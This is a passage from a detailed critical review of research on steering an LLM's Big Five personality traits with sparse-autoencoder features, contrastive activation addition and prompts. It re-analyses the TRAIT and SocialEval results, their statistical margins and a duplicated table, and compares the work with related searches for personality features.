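Two psychology professionals judged whether options from 200 items were high or low on a trait, and were right 97.5 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues also told models to be high or low on a trait, and the Big Five scores moved as expected in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best of the other tests. These checks suggest that the options differ on the intended trait, but they may also differ in other ways. When the researchers trained a classifier on TRAIT and tested it on a 300-item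 questionnaire, it identified the level as high or low correctly 93 per cent of the time, but the trait only 64 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark psychometrically validated, but that description fits the original questionnaires better than the scenarios GPT-4 wrote. TRAIT answers are also less stable than one might expect from such a large benchmark. On the Big Five items, paraphrasing the question changed whether the answer was high or low 24.5 per cent of the time, and swapping the positions of the high and low options changed it 33.5 per cent of the time.

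### From option probabilities to written answers

In the standard scoring, Lee and colleagues read off the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D instead of having it write an answer. They do this twice, with the high options at A and C and then at B and D, because models may favour a letter whatever it stands for. They then count the option with the highest average probability across the two orders as the model's choice. Suppose a high option gets 0.40 at A and then 0.30 at B, while a low option gets 0.35 at B and then 0.50 at A. The high option scores higher in the first order, but the low option is the choice because its average is 0.425 and the high option's is 0.35.

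This method can hide a breakdown, since even a model that can only repeat one phrase gives some letter the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model write out its reasoning and name an option. A program then extracted the choice and marked the answer as invalid if it was incoherent, ignored the instructions or named no option. They report two measures:

trait score = high-trait choices / valid answers

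valid rate = valid answers / all answers

The change is sensible, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those from the standard method. The researchers don't report how accurate the extraction program is, or whether they still swapped the order of the options. If they used a single order, steering could move the score by changing which letter the model favours. This could explain a shift of a few percentage points, but is unlikely to explain the largest shifts.

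### Why the two measures belong together

Zhang and colleagues also tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which needs no SAE. Researchers average the model's activations over two contrasting sets of examples, take the difference between the averages and add a multiple of it to the residual stream. Steering towards high neuroticism with CAA raised the trait score from 0.212 to 0.929, but the valid rate was only 0.141.

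The papers don't state how many items each trait had, but the published figures imply 1,000. Every score they give to four decimal places matches a whole number of answers if each trait had 1,000 items, and an even split of TRAIT's 8,000 items would give the same number. The neuroticism score of 0.929 therefore comes from 131 high choices and 10 low ones, with no usable answer to the other 859 items.

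We can't assume that the missing answers would have resembled the valid ones. Depending on what they would have been, the share of high choices over all 1,000 items could be anywhere from 13 to 99 per cent for CAA in the high direction. In the low direction, with 283 valid answers, it could be from 4 to 75 per cent. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model would have been more neurotic in the high direction. For the SAE feature, the ranges are 42 to 46 per cent in the high direction and 10 to 15 per cent in the low direction, and they don't overlap.

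The researchers print one failure, in which a user asks whether to text someone called Edguin to apologise. The steered model writes that it feels stuck and doesn't know what to do, repeats this more than 20 times and never gives any advice. A high valid rate alone doesn't show that a direction shifts choices, because a direction with no effect would leave the valid rate unchanged.

### The results

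The third method compared is P2, a published prompting method that describes the target personality to the model. In both tables, the figure before each slash is for steering or prompting towards the high pole, and the figure after it is for the low pole.

| Trait score | No intervention | SAE feature | CAA | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 / 0.628 | 0.807 / 0.422 | 0.758 / 0.610 |
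| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 / 0.829 | 0.715 / 0.763 | 0.861 / 0.822 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 / 0.397 | 0.295 / 0.143 | 0.572 / 0.215 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 / 0.102 | 0.929 / 0.127 | 0.221 / 0.126 |
| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 / 0.516 | 0.614 / 0.352 | 0.616 / 0.403 |

| Valid rate | No intervention | SAE feature | CAA | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.960 | 0.942 / 0.994 | 0.993 / 0.987 | 0.989 / 0.968 |
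| Conscientiousness | 0.958 | 0.961 / 0.985 | 0.930 / 0.800 | 0.985 / 0.976 |
| Extraversion | 0.977 | 0.985 / 0.972 | 0.924 / 0.862 | 0.987 / 0.983 |
| Neuroticism | 0.959 | 0.961 / 0.944 | 0.141 / 0.283 | 0.969 / 0.983 |
| Openness | 0.959 | 0.951 / 0.947 | 0.938 / 0.971 | 0.969 / 0.990 |

With the SAE features, the valid rate never falls below 0.94, so the steered model can still read a scenario and choose an option. Zhang and colleagues also point out that for all five traits, the score is highest with positive steering, lowest with negative steering and in between without steering. They conclude that the features control the traits in both directions.

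### Does two-way control hold for all five traits?

The expected order is weak evidence by itself, because the three scores for a feature with no effect would fall in that order by chance about one time in six. The sizes of the shifts are more informative, and the next table compares them with the error we would expect from a sample of 1,000 items. The spread is the score with positive steering minus the score with negative steering. The odds ratio compares the odds of a high choice under positive and negative steering, which accounts for scores near 0 or 1 having less room to move.

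| Trait | Shift up | Shift down | Spread, with 95% margin | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.230 | −0.110 | 0.340 ± 0.037 | 7.0 |
| Extraversion | +0.215 | −0.049 | 0.264 ± 0.043 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | +0.079 | −0.077 | 0.157 ± 0.040 | 2.2 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.035 | −0.040 | 0.075 ± 0.030 | 1.9 |
| Openness | +0.022 | −0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.045 | 1.1 |

The neuroticism feature more than doubles the share of high choices in one direction and halves it in the other. The agreeableness feature also shifts choices in both directions. Conscientiousness has a much smaller spread than agreeableness but a similar odds ratio, because the unsteered model already chooses the high option 87 per cent of the time. The extraversion feature mainly increases high choices, and its downward shift is only slightly larger than its margin of error of 0.044.

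The openness result is indistinguishable from no effect. The model made 517 high choices out of 951 valid answers with positive steering and 489 out of 947 with negative steering. The standard error of each score is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 951) ≈ √(0.52 × 0.48 / 947) ≈ 0.016

and that of the difference is about 0.023, so the spread of 0.027 is only 1.2 standard errors. Without steering, the model made 500 high choices out of 959. A ceiling can't explain the small effect, because a score near 0.5 has plenty of room to move either way.

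The margins treat the two runs as separate samples, but both used the same items, so a paired comparison could be more precise. About 900 items have valid answers in both runs, where the spread corresponds to a net gain of roughly 25 high choices. This gain would be statistically significant if fewer than about 160 items had changed level in total. If steering changed as many answers as a paraphrase does, the total would be about 220, and the gain would not be significant. Zhang and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the answers to each item.

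TRAIT's items also come in groups of five that share a personality description, so the true margins of error are somewhat wider. This could make the downward shift for extraversion uncertain, but not the larger effects. The claim of two-way control therefore holds for neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness, is less secure for extraversion and has no real support for openness.

For the traits that do shift, the results are better evidence than a change of tone would be, because the model has to recommend something different. In the walking item, a preference for words like "energy" and "lively" wouldn't obviously favour either option. It could still affect the choice indirectly, because the model writes its reasoning before it chooses, and an enthusiastic paragraph might lead it to the sociable option. Also running the standard scoring, in which the model chooses a letter before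 writing any reasoning, would help to show whether the feature affects the choice directly or through the wording of the reasoning.

### Do SAE features steer better than CAA or a prompt?

In January, Zhang and colleagues claimed "superior stability and performance" over methods such as CAA. Their results support the stability claim, at least at the strengths they used, but the spreads don't show a general advantage in performance.

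| Spread | SAE feature | CAA | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.157 | 0.385 | 0.149 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.075 | −0.048 | 0.039 |
| Extraversion | 0.264 | 0.152 | 0.358 |
| Neuroticism | 0.340 | 0.802, few valid answers | 0.095 |
| Openness | 0.027 | 0.262 | 0.213 |

CAA moves agreeableness more than twice as far as the SAE feature does and openness almost ten times as far, with valid rates of at least 0.938. P2 has the widest spread for extraversion and also moves openness much further than the SAE feature does. The SAE feature is the best method for neuroticism and conscientiousness, where CAA either breaks the model or lowers the score whichever direction it steers. CAA also lowers extraversion in both steering directions.

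Zhang and colleagues applied CAA for openness at layer 6, the same layer as their openness feature, 4344. So changing the activations at that layer can change the model's choices on openness, but feature 4344 captures little of what changes them. This fits the earlier suspicion that the feature responds to convention as a topic.

The settings were probably unfair to CAA. The researchers checked the strength of the SAE steering with ablation experiments, but took CAA's strength of ±2 from the original CAA work, which used Llama 2. A strength of 2 means twice the distance between the two average activations, and that distance can vary between models, layers and traits. They also applied each CAA vector at the layer of the chosen SAE feature, without searching for the layer where CAA worked best.

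The failures suggest that the push was too strong. The repeated text about feeling stuck is highly neurotic, so the direction seems to carry the trait even though the model can no longer answer. A weaker push might have changed neuroticism while leaving most answers valid. An excessive push may also explain why extraversion and conscientiousness fell whichever way the model was pushed, since it can disrupt answers in either direction. The openness feature might do better at a higher strength than the one used, which the July paper gives as ±1 and the January paper as ±5.

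P2 is an equally limited stand-in for prompting. Its high-neuroticism prompt raised the score only from 0.212 to 0.221. Lee and colleagues also found high neuroticism hard to elicit, but their prompts still led four other models to choose high-neuroticism options 72 per cent of the time on average. They tried three prompting methods, one of them from the paper that introduced P2, and added a description of each trait. The models and scoring differ, so we can't expect the same figure here, but P2's weak result isn't enough to conclude that prompts can't make a model choose neurotic options. In July, Zhang and colleagues more carefully attributed the result to "this particular persona intervention".

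A better comparison would use, say, 200 items per trait to choose each method's strength and layer, while keeping the valid rate at 0.95 or higher, and then measure the spread on the other 800 items.

### What larger comparisons found

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They took lists of concepts from published SAE labels, sampled 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models, and used an AI judge to rate steered answers from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall rating is the harmonic mean:

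rating = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall rating of 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the overall rating zero. A model that kept repeating an anxious phrase would therefore score zero, however neurotic it sounded. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the ten instructions for each concept and tested the best setting on the other half.

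In AxBench, prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features steered less well than a difference in means, which uses essentially the same calculation as CAA. This makes it more likely that a tuned CAA would have done better against the features for personality, although most of AxBench's concepts are probably narrower than a trait (its example is the Golden Gate Bridge).

A poor SAE result can also come from choosing the wrong feature or giving it the wrong label. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely active in others, and tuned the strength for each one. On several topics, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting still worked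 better overall.

Their result supports the reasoning behind the search for personality features, because a feature's activity on labelled text predicted well what it did when amplified. Removing the output score, the filter that Arad and colleagues proposed, made only a modest difference. But simple topics are easier to label than traits, and the prediction can fail, as it did for the conscientiousness candidate that separated the poles well but did not change the answers.

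Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features introduced the intended concept almost as well as prompting did, so the remaining gap in the overall rating must come mostly from fluency and relevance. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. The valid rate, like the judge in the steering tests, could easily miss such damage. Rating the advice itself would show whether the SAE features make it worse.

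### How new are the situations?

TRAIT is a useful test because it differs from the matched pairs in three ways. Its seed statements come from a different questionnaire, GPT-4 wrote the scenarios instead of Qwen, and the model advises a user instead of reading a first-person reaction. Features that depended on the exact format of the pairs or on phrases Qwen often uses would probably not shift choices on TRAIT.

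The two sets are still not independent samples of real-life situations. Language models expanded both from short psychological statements, and researchers had also distilled ATOMIC10×, the source of TRAIT's situations, from a language model. Like the pairs, TRAIT is in English and concentrates on situations in which a trait is likely to matter. Lee and colleagues also used the same 30 facets to check that TRAIT's Big Five items covered each trait evenly. The situation categories behind the pairs are broad, such as someone needing help, so many TRAIT scenarios must be new examples of those categories.

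Zhang and colleagues describe the situations as separate and diverse but report no check for overlap. They could measure how similar each TRAIT item is to its nearest matched pair, and see whether the steering effect shrinks as similarity falls. A feature for a general trait should keep most of its effect on the items least similar to the matched pairs.

The averages also don't show how widely each effect spreads. The rise of 0.215 in extraversion could come from a modest change in many kinds of situation or a complete change in a fifth of them. TRAIT's groups of five would help distinguish these cases, because each group puts one personality description into different circumstances. Without steering, the choices often depend on those circumstances. Across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, the five answers split three to two for 53 per cent of the extraversion descriptions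 and were all high or all low for only 14 per cent. A steering effect that raised the number of high choices in most groups would be much closer to what psychologists mean by a trait than one that changed every answer in a few groups and none in the rest.

The results also don't show that each feature affects only its own trait. Zhang and colleagues report how the neuroticism feature changes neuroticism, but not whether it also lowers conscientiousness or agreeableness. Traits can easily mix. In the Edguin item, one high-neuroticism option is to call him before any bad feeling festers, which a considerate or conscientious friend could equally advise. Running all five features on all 5,000 Big Five items would show whether steering changes one trait or several.

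## Do they change social behaviour as psychology predicts, and would that show a personality?

Psychologists value trait measures because they help predict how people behave elsewhere, such as whether an employee keeps promises or gets on with colleagues. To look for a similar link in their model, Zhang and colleagues steered it with the same five features while it took a test of social skills. They concluded that the gains and losses in its scores match established findings about people. Some of the published scores fit that conclusion, but many are based on only a few answers, and several contradict it.

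### What SocialEval measures

For the test, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese, as described in *SocialEval*. GPT-4o translated the stories into English, and professional translators checked the results. At each branching point, the main character has several possible lines, each showing one or more of 32 abilities from the Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI), which psychologists developed for people. BESSI groups the abilities into five aspects: social engagement, cooperation, self-management, emotional resilience and innovation.

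Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's ability task, in which the model plays the main character, reads the conversation so far and answers a multiple-choice question about what to say. In one story, three bullies corner a schoolboy called Ming Qin in the toilets and demand money. The question for persuasive skill is what he should say to escape safely, at least for now. The right answer is to hand over all his money and beg them to let him go. The wrong answers include handing over the money with a threat to tell the teacher, and advising the bullies to earn money honestly.

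This format measures whether the model recognises the right line, which is different from what it is inclined to say. A bold person might know that begging is safest and still refuse to beg. Steering towards extraversion could therefore lower the model's score on Ming Qin's question, even though we normally expect extraverts to be persuasive.

The test leaves plenty of room for scores to rise or fall. Twenty graduate students averaged 79 per cent in English, and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model scored 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report unsteered scores of 39 to 64 per cent for their model, depending on the ability tested.

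### Results that fit and results that don't

Ten of the 67 results that Zhang and colleagues report appear below. They give only proportions, so the numbers of correct answers shown here are the smallest that plausibly fit those proportions. The change is the result with positive steering minus the result with negative steering, and its margin of error is calculated as if the two runs were separate samples.

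| Feature | Ability | Negative / none / positive | Correct answers, negative → positive | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 0.446 / 0.571 / 0.618 | 25 of 56 → 34 of 55 | +0.17 ± 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | Teamwork | 0.435 / 0.611 / 0.632 | 30 of 69 → 43 of 68 | +0.20 ± 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | Responsibility management | 0.655 / 0.571 / 0.431 | 38 of 58 → 25 of 58 | −0.22 ± 0.18 |
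| Neuroticism | Goal regulation | 0.453 / 0.389 / 0.352 | 24 of 53 → 19 of 54 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 0.470 / 0.500 / 0.561 | 39 of 83 → 46 of 82 | +0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | Social warmth | 0.494 / 0.500 / 0.506 | 41 of 83 → 42 of 83 | +0.01 ± 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 0.294 / 0.515 / 0.515 | 10 of 34 → 17 of 33 | +0.22 ± 0.23 |
| Extraversion | Organisational skill | 0.364 / 0.545 / 0.636 | 4 of 11 → 7 of 11 | +0.27 ± 0.40 |
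| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 0.629 / 0.465 / 0.357 | 44 of 70 → 25 of 70 | −0.27 ± 0.16 |
| Openness | Creative skill | 0.600 / 0.633 / 0.633 | 18 of 30 → 19 of 30 | +0.03 ± 0.25 |

The conscientiousness and neuroticism features produce the most convincing results. Responsibility management, which means keeping commitments, moves in opposite directions under the two features, as we would expect. The neuroticism feature also lowers goal regulation, though only by five answers, and lowers the capacity to trust others from 0.627 to 0.463. Zhang and colleagues link the loss of trust to the sensitivity to threat that psychologists find in highly neurotic people.

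The results for social warmth fit psychology's predictions badly. Making other people feel welcome is close to the core of agreeableness, yet the agreeableness feature changes the score by only one answer, while the neuroticism feature raises it by seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neuroticism may make the model's output more emotionally expressive. That might help if the model wrote its own lines, but here it chooses among lines that the screenwriters wrote.

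Extraversion raises organisational skill, which Zhang and colleagues list as an additional gain without explaining it. Extraversion's effect on ethical competence is the clearest in all five tables, at more than three standard errors, but their discussion of extraversion doesn't mention it. They describe "pronounced" improvements for openness, "most notably creative skill", although positive steering did not change the creative score and negative steering lowered it by one answer in 30.

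### How many answers are behind the scores?

The organisational skill scores across the tables are 0.3636, 0.4545, 0.5455, 0.6364 and 0.8182, which correspond to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 correct answers out of 11. With 11 items, one changed answer moves the score by nine percentage points. Artistic skill appears to have 13 items and abstract thinking 15.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the items are unevenly spread over the abilities. The published version of their paper, *SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), charts the number of items for each of the five aspects, from 1,548 for self-management down to 296 for innovation, but not for each ability. An item can count towards more than one ability. For the five cooperation abilities, the smallest item counts that fit the steering results add up to about 450, while the chart gives 843. Zhang and colleagues may have used only part of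 the benchmark, such as items that test a single ability, but they don't say so.

Five of the 67 changes exceed two standard errors:

- Conscientiousness raises teamwork and ethical competence.
- Neuroticism lowers responsibility management and trust.
- Extraversion lowers ethical competence.

Five features and 32 abilities make 160 combinations. If steering had no effect, about seven of these would still show changes larger than two standard errors by chance, so the number of large changes is no evidence that the features work. The extraversion result is probably real, though, because a change that large would occur by chance only about once in 1,200 comparisons.

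As with TRAIT, a paired comparison could detect smaller effects. But the benchmark has about 16 items per story, and these share characters and plot, so a feature that changed how the model understood Ming Qin's situation could alter several answers together.

### Four results appear twice

The tables for extraversion and neuroticism have four identical rows:

| Ability | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
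|---|---|---|---|
| Energy regulation | 0.6429 | 0.5476 | 0.4500 |
| Impulse regulation | 0.5882 | 0.5595 | 0.4390 |
| Persuasive skill | 0.4571 | 0.4571 | 0.4563 |
| Conversational skill | 0.5932 | 0.5862 | 0.5439 |

The unsteered scores should match, because they come from the same model. But all eight steered scores also match to four decimal places, even though they come from two different features at different layers. This is almost certainly a copying error, and readers can't tell from the July paper which trait the numbers belong to.

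The error matters most for extraversion, because energy regulation, conversation and persuasion are three of the five social engagement abilities. If the rows do belong to extraversion, the feature makes the model worse at conversation. Otherwise, the only published social engagement result for extraversion is expressive skill, which rises from 0.415 to 0.521, because leadership is missing from the table.

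### What the tables leave out

Zhang and colleagues print 67 of the 160 combinations, in tables they label "characteristic" results. They mark the higher and lower pole "where a clear shift is observed", but give no rule for what counts as clear. The printed results include the change of one answer in social warmth.

The largest gaps in the evidence are in self-management, the group of abilities we would most expect a conscientiousness feature to improve. The conscientiousness table has only two of the 12, responsibility management and self-reflection, and leaves out organisation, task management, time management and goal regulation, among others. The text also claims substantial gains in detail management and impulse regulation, but the table has no row for either.

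All 11 abilities in that table rise with positive steering and fall with negative steering. Zhang and colleagues argue that each feature has its own mix of benefits and drawbacks, rather than making the model uniformly better or worse, but their published results for conscientiousness show no drawbacks. A simpler explanation is that the feature makes the model more or less careful on tests, which would affect its score on almost any ability. Similarly, 17 of the 20 neuroticism results get worse, which could happen if the feature simply distracted the model.

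Zhang and colleagues compared their results with human research after obtaining them, so they could look for a study or an interpretation to explain each rise or fall. Personality psychology is large enough to supply many. They cite a review of 142 meta-analyses as evidence that agreeableness is positively associated with outcomes overall, especially prosocial behaviour. Seven of the ten abilities in their agreeableness table fall, which they interpret as agreeableness mildly hindering self-directed work. Both interpretations could be right, but they aren't predictions, because this approach can explain gains and losses equally well.

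In January, Zhang and colleagues named the pattern "Functional Faithfulness", meaning that steering one feature causes "coherent and predictable shifts" that fit its trait. They also claimed to be the first to show that a model's internal representations align with psychological meta-analyses. The July paper drops the term and claims only that the changes "correspond to" findings about people. Even this weaker claim needs a test that the results could have failed.

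### How to test the match with psychology

Researchers could state their predictions before steering the model and then count how many come true. A simple set of predictions is available because the inventory's five aspects pair naturally with the Big Five. An agreeableness feature should improve cooperation, a conscientiousness feature self-management, an extraversion feature social engagement and an openness feature innovation, while a neuroticism feature should weaken emotional resilience. This gives one prediction for each of the 32 abilities.

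Applying these predictions to the published results gives the following count.

| Feature | Aspect | Abilities | Results printed | In the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Cooperation | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Conscientiousness | Self-management | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Extraversion | Social engagement | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Neuroticism | Emotional resilience | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Openness | Innovation | 5 | 2 | 1 |
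| Total | | 32 | 13 | 9 |

Coin tosses would get at least nine of the 13 directions right about 13 per cent of the time. Without the four duplicated results, the score is eight out of nine, which is much less likely to happen by chance. The verdict therefore depends on an apparent copying error and on 19 results that Zhang and colleagues don't print. They could complete the count without new experiments.

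Getting 22 hits from all 32 results would be persuasive, since luck alone would produce at least that many only 2.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the results are independent, which they aren't if a feature makes the model generally better or worse at the test. A supposed conscientiousness feature with such a general effect could score 12 hits out of 12 while being unrelated to conscientiousness.

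Two additions would deal with this problem. One is to predict contrasts, for example that the conscientiousness feature improves self-management more than it improves innovation. The other is to steer with a hundred randomly chosen features at the same layers and strengths, and count how many of the predicted changes they produce. If many did as well as the personality features, the match with psychology would mean little.

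Predicting the sizes of the effects as well as their directions would be a much harder test. Researchers could give a few hundred people the inventory and a Big Five questionnaire, calculate how strongly each trait correlates with each ability, and compare those 160 correlations with the 160 steering effects. The model should show large effects where the human correlations are large.

SocialEval's other task would come closer to measuring behaviour. The model chooses the main character's lines throughout a story, and its choices determine whether the character reaches a goal. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to choose positive behaviour even when it makes them fail, and that they do worst in stories about competition, manipulation and conflict. This suggests that steering a model away from agreeableness should help it reach its goals in those stories and hinder it in stories about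 cooperation.

They also checked whether these choices resemble what models say when given no options. Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own next line at 100 points in the English stories, and human annotators judged that 56 per cent of the lines meant something similar to one of the options. When there was a similar option, the model chose it 74 per cent of the time. The choices are therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to what the model would say freely. The weakness is the small number of stories, with only 27 about competition and 20 about manipulation or conflict.

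### The case for "trait-like representations"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models contain "controllable trait-like representations" that connect internal states, responses to situations and wider behaviour. They base this on three results: the features are active on descriptions of trait-related reactions, steering with them changes the model's choices on TRAIT, and the same steering changes its performance on SocialEval.

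The argument is strong because the same feature has to pass every test. A feature for Qwen's favourite phrases, for example, probably wouldn't change answers about stories by Chinese screenwriters. Steering also shows that the feature causes the change, which a correlation between two test scores can't show.

But the chain has to hold for each trait separately. It is strongest for neuroticism, where the feature separates the pairs well, has the largest effect on TRAIT and lowers responsibility and trust on SocialEval. For openness, the chain fails at the second step, because the feature has no measurable effect on openness choices. None of its ten printed SocialEval changes exceeds two standard errors either. Even if some of those changes are real, they are poor evidence of how openness affects social skills, because the feature doesn't make the model's choices more open.

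For agreeableness and extraversion, the first two steps hold reasonably well, but the third is doubtful. The clearest effect of agreeableness is that negative steering makes the model worse at anger management. The clearest effect of extraversion is on ethical competence, which Zhang and colleagues neither predicted nor explain.

### What a personality test measures in a language model

The word "trait-like" also raises the older problem that personality tests validated on people may measure something else in a language model. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies of this problem, and it is one reason they looked beyond questionnaires.

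Personality questionnaires usually include reversed items, such as "I am reserved" on an extraversion scale, partly to catch people who agree with everything. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Tom Sühr and colleagues, 2025) found that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. Suppose a model gives the top rating of 5 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved". Scoring turns the second answer into 6 − 5 = 1, so the average is 3. In a person, that score would suggest moderate extraversion, but here it shows only that the model tends to agree.

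They also prompted models to simulate different personalities and analysed how the answers varied together. When people fill in these questionnaires, their answers to items about the same trait vary together, which is the main evidence for five separate traits. The models' answers did not separate clearly into the same five groups. A model's extraversion score may therefore not measure the same thing as a person's, even if the scores are equal.

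*The Personality Illusion* (Pengrui Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' questionnaire scores predict their behaviour on tasks, including tests of risk-taking and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the questionnaire answers more stable and their pattern more human-like, but the answers did not reliably predict behaviour on the tasks. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its self-description as intended, but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

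The best evidence for the tests comes from *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating and Shaping Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which Greg Serapio-García and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They applied the checks that psychologists use for a new test, such as whether items about the same trait agree and whether two questionnaires give matching scores. Some models passed under specific prompts, particularly larger ones with instruction tuning. Prompts could also raise or lower a chosen trait, and the questionnaire scores then corresponded to the personality expressed in the models' social media posts.

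These findings conflict less than they appear to. A model told to be extraverted can follow that instruction in two questionnaires and a cheerful post, since each requires the model to describe an extravert. The instruction gives it much less guidance on a task about risk. Serapio-García and colleagues show that a well-designed test can measure the personality a model expresses in its text. They don't show whether that personality guides the model's decisions, and Han and colleagues found that link to be weak.

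Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with self-reports by never asking the steered model to describe itself. TRAIT and SocialEval both require it to choose between options, and the shifts on TRAIT are evidence that at least some features affect more than the model's self-description. But both tests describe social situations in words, and their options often make the trait obvious. It would be useful to test steering on the tasks that Han and colleagues used. If the neuroticism feature changed how much risk the model took in a game that never mentioned feelings, steering would have changed the kind of behaviour that personality prompts largely failed to change.

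### Representing a trait and having it

Even if a feature passed all these tests, the model might still not have the trait, just as an actor can play an anxious person all evening at a director's request without being anxious offstage.

Steering shows what the model does when researchers add the feature's direction to its activations, while a disposition concerns what the model does without that addition. SocialEval makes the two harder to tell apart because it instructs the model to play a character, such as Ming Qin, with a given history and goals. A change in the answers could mean that the model now plays Ming Qin differently, or that its estimate of what someone like him should say has changed.

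The feature's activity during ordinary conversation would be more informative, provided researchers separated the model's own tendencies from the subject under discussion. If a user writes that their sister panics before every exam, a feature for anxiety should be active whether or not the model is inclined to be anxious. Researchers would need to check whether the feature is also active when the model gives advice on subjects unrelated to anxiety, and whether its activity predicts if that advice will be calm or worried.

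Researchers could then remove the feature by setting its value to zero. Without steering, the model chooses the high-neuroticism option on about 21 per cent of TRAIT items. If the feature contributes to those choices, removing it should make them less common. If they stay as common, researchers can use the feature to make the model behave neurotically, but it doesn't explain the neurotic choices the model makes without steering.

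## Do other searches for personality features agree?

If a language model represents personality traits consistently, researchers who start from different examples should find similar representations. Several groups have searched for them, and most contrast the two ends of a trait, as Zhang and colleagues do. They differ in how they produce the contrast and in whether they extract SAE features, single neurons or whole directions in the residual stream. An early example, *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering* (2024), steered features for background influences on personality, such as cultural norms and stress.

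### The same model, with status updates

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) is the closest comparison because it searched the same DeepSeek model. Courtis and Hu had the model write 12,000 Facebook-style status updates at different levels of each trait, from 1 to 9. Levels 7 to 9 formed the high set and levels 1 to 3 the low set. They also used persona prompts, which told the model to be "outgoing" and "energetic" or "reserved and introspective", but they don't fully explain how they combined the two kinds of text.

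Their examples show how the topic can change along with the trait when situations aren't matched. In the high-conscientiousness update, someone finishes a book on time management, and in the low one, someone breaks a diet. The high-neuroticism update is about a nightmare of a week, and the low one is about a music playlist. Features for books, food or music could therefore help to separate these updates. Some of these differences will average out over thousands of updates, but topic differences will remain if the model habitually has conscientious people write about work and disorganised people write about their free time.

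Courtis and Hu used a single SAE, for layer 19, that other developers had trained on real conversations with chatbots. It has 32,768 features, as many as each of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues used. But the five features Zhang's group chose are at layers 6 to 13, so the two searches could not have picked the same features even if their findings about personality matched.

### Encoding an average is not averaging the encodings

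For each example, Courtis and Hu recorded the activation vector at the last token. They averaged these vectors over each set and then passed the two averages through the SAE's encoder, E:

Δz = E(μ_high) − E(μ_low)

They ranked the features by the size of their entries in Δz. The more usual order is to encode every example first and then average the feature values. Averaging first gives different results because the encoder's last step, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. In this invented case, two features each have five high-trait examples and are off in all the low-trait ones.

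| Feature | Values before ReLU | Average of the encoded values | Encoded average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Feature A ranks first if we encode before averaging, but drops to zero if we average first, because its mean value before ReLU is −0.4. Averaging first can never give a feature a higher value than encoding first. Averaging first therefore favours features that are weakly active in most examples over features that are strongly active in a few. This is reasonable in a search for traits, but it could easily miss a feature like the agreeableness one from the matched pairs, which is active in only 40 per cent of the high sentences.

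If a feature is on for both averages, the encoder's offset cancels and the formula simplifies to

Δz_i = w_i · (μ_high − μ_low)

where w_i is the feature's row of encoder weights. The vector in brackets is the mean difference that CAA adds to the residual stream. In these cases, Courtis and Hu are in effect calculating a CAA direction and asking which SAE features overlap with it most.

Averages are also unusual inputs for an SAE that learned from single tokens. Der and colleagues found that such an SAE reconstructs averages over a whole message poorly, and it may have similar trouble with averages over many different messages. Reading only the last token can find features like the conscientiousness feature that is active on the closing full stop, but can miss a feature that responds to "gently" in the middle of a sentence.

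### Steering with several features at once

Zhang and colleagues steer with one feature at a time. Courtis and Hu add a group of features that go with the trait and subtract a group that go with its absence:

h′ = h + α_high Σ |Δz_i| u_i + α_low Σ |Δz_j| u_j

Each u is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The strength α_high is positive and α_low is negative. Features with a larger difference between the sets get a larger push.

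A grid search set the two strengths and the number of features in each group. It began with five values for each of these four settings, or 625 combinations, and then refined the best one. The search rewarded text whose embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, was close to that of reference texts high in the trait. It penalised any loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

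Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and people then read pairs of journal posts, one steered and one not, and chose the post that showed more of the trait. The table gives the share of correct, high-confidence classifications.

| Trait | Language-model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

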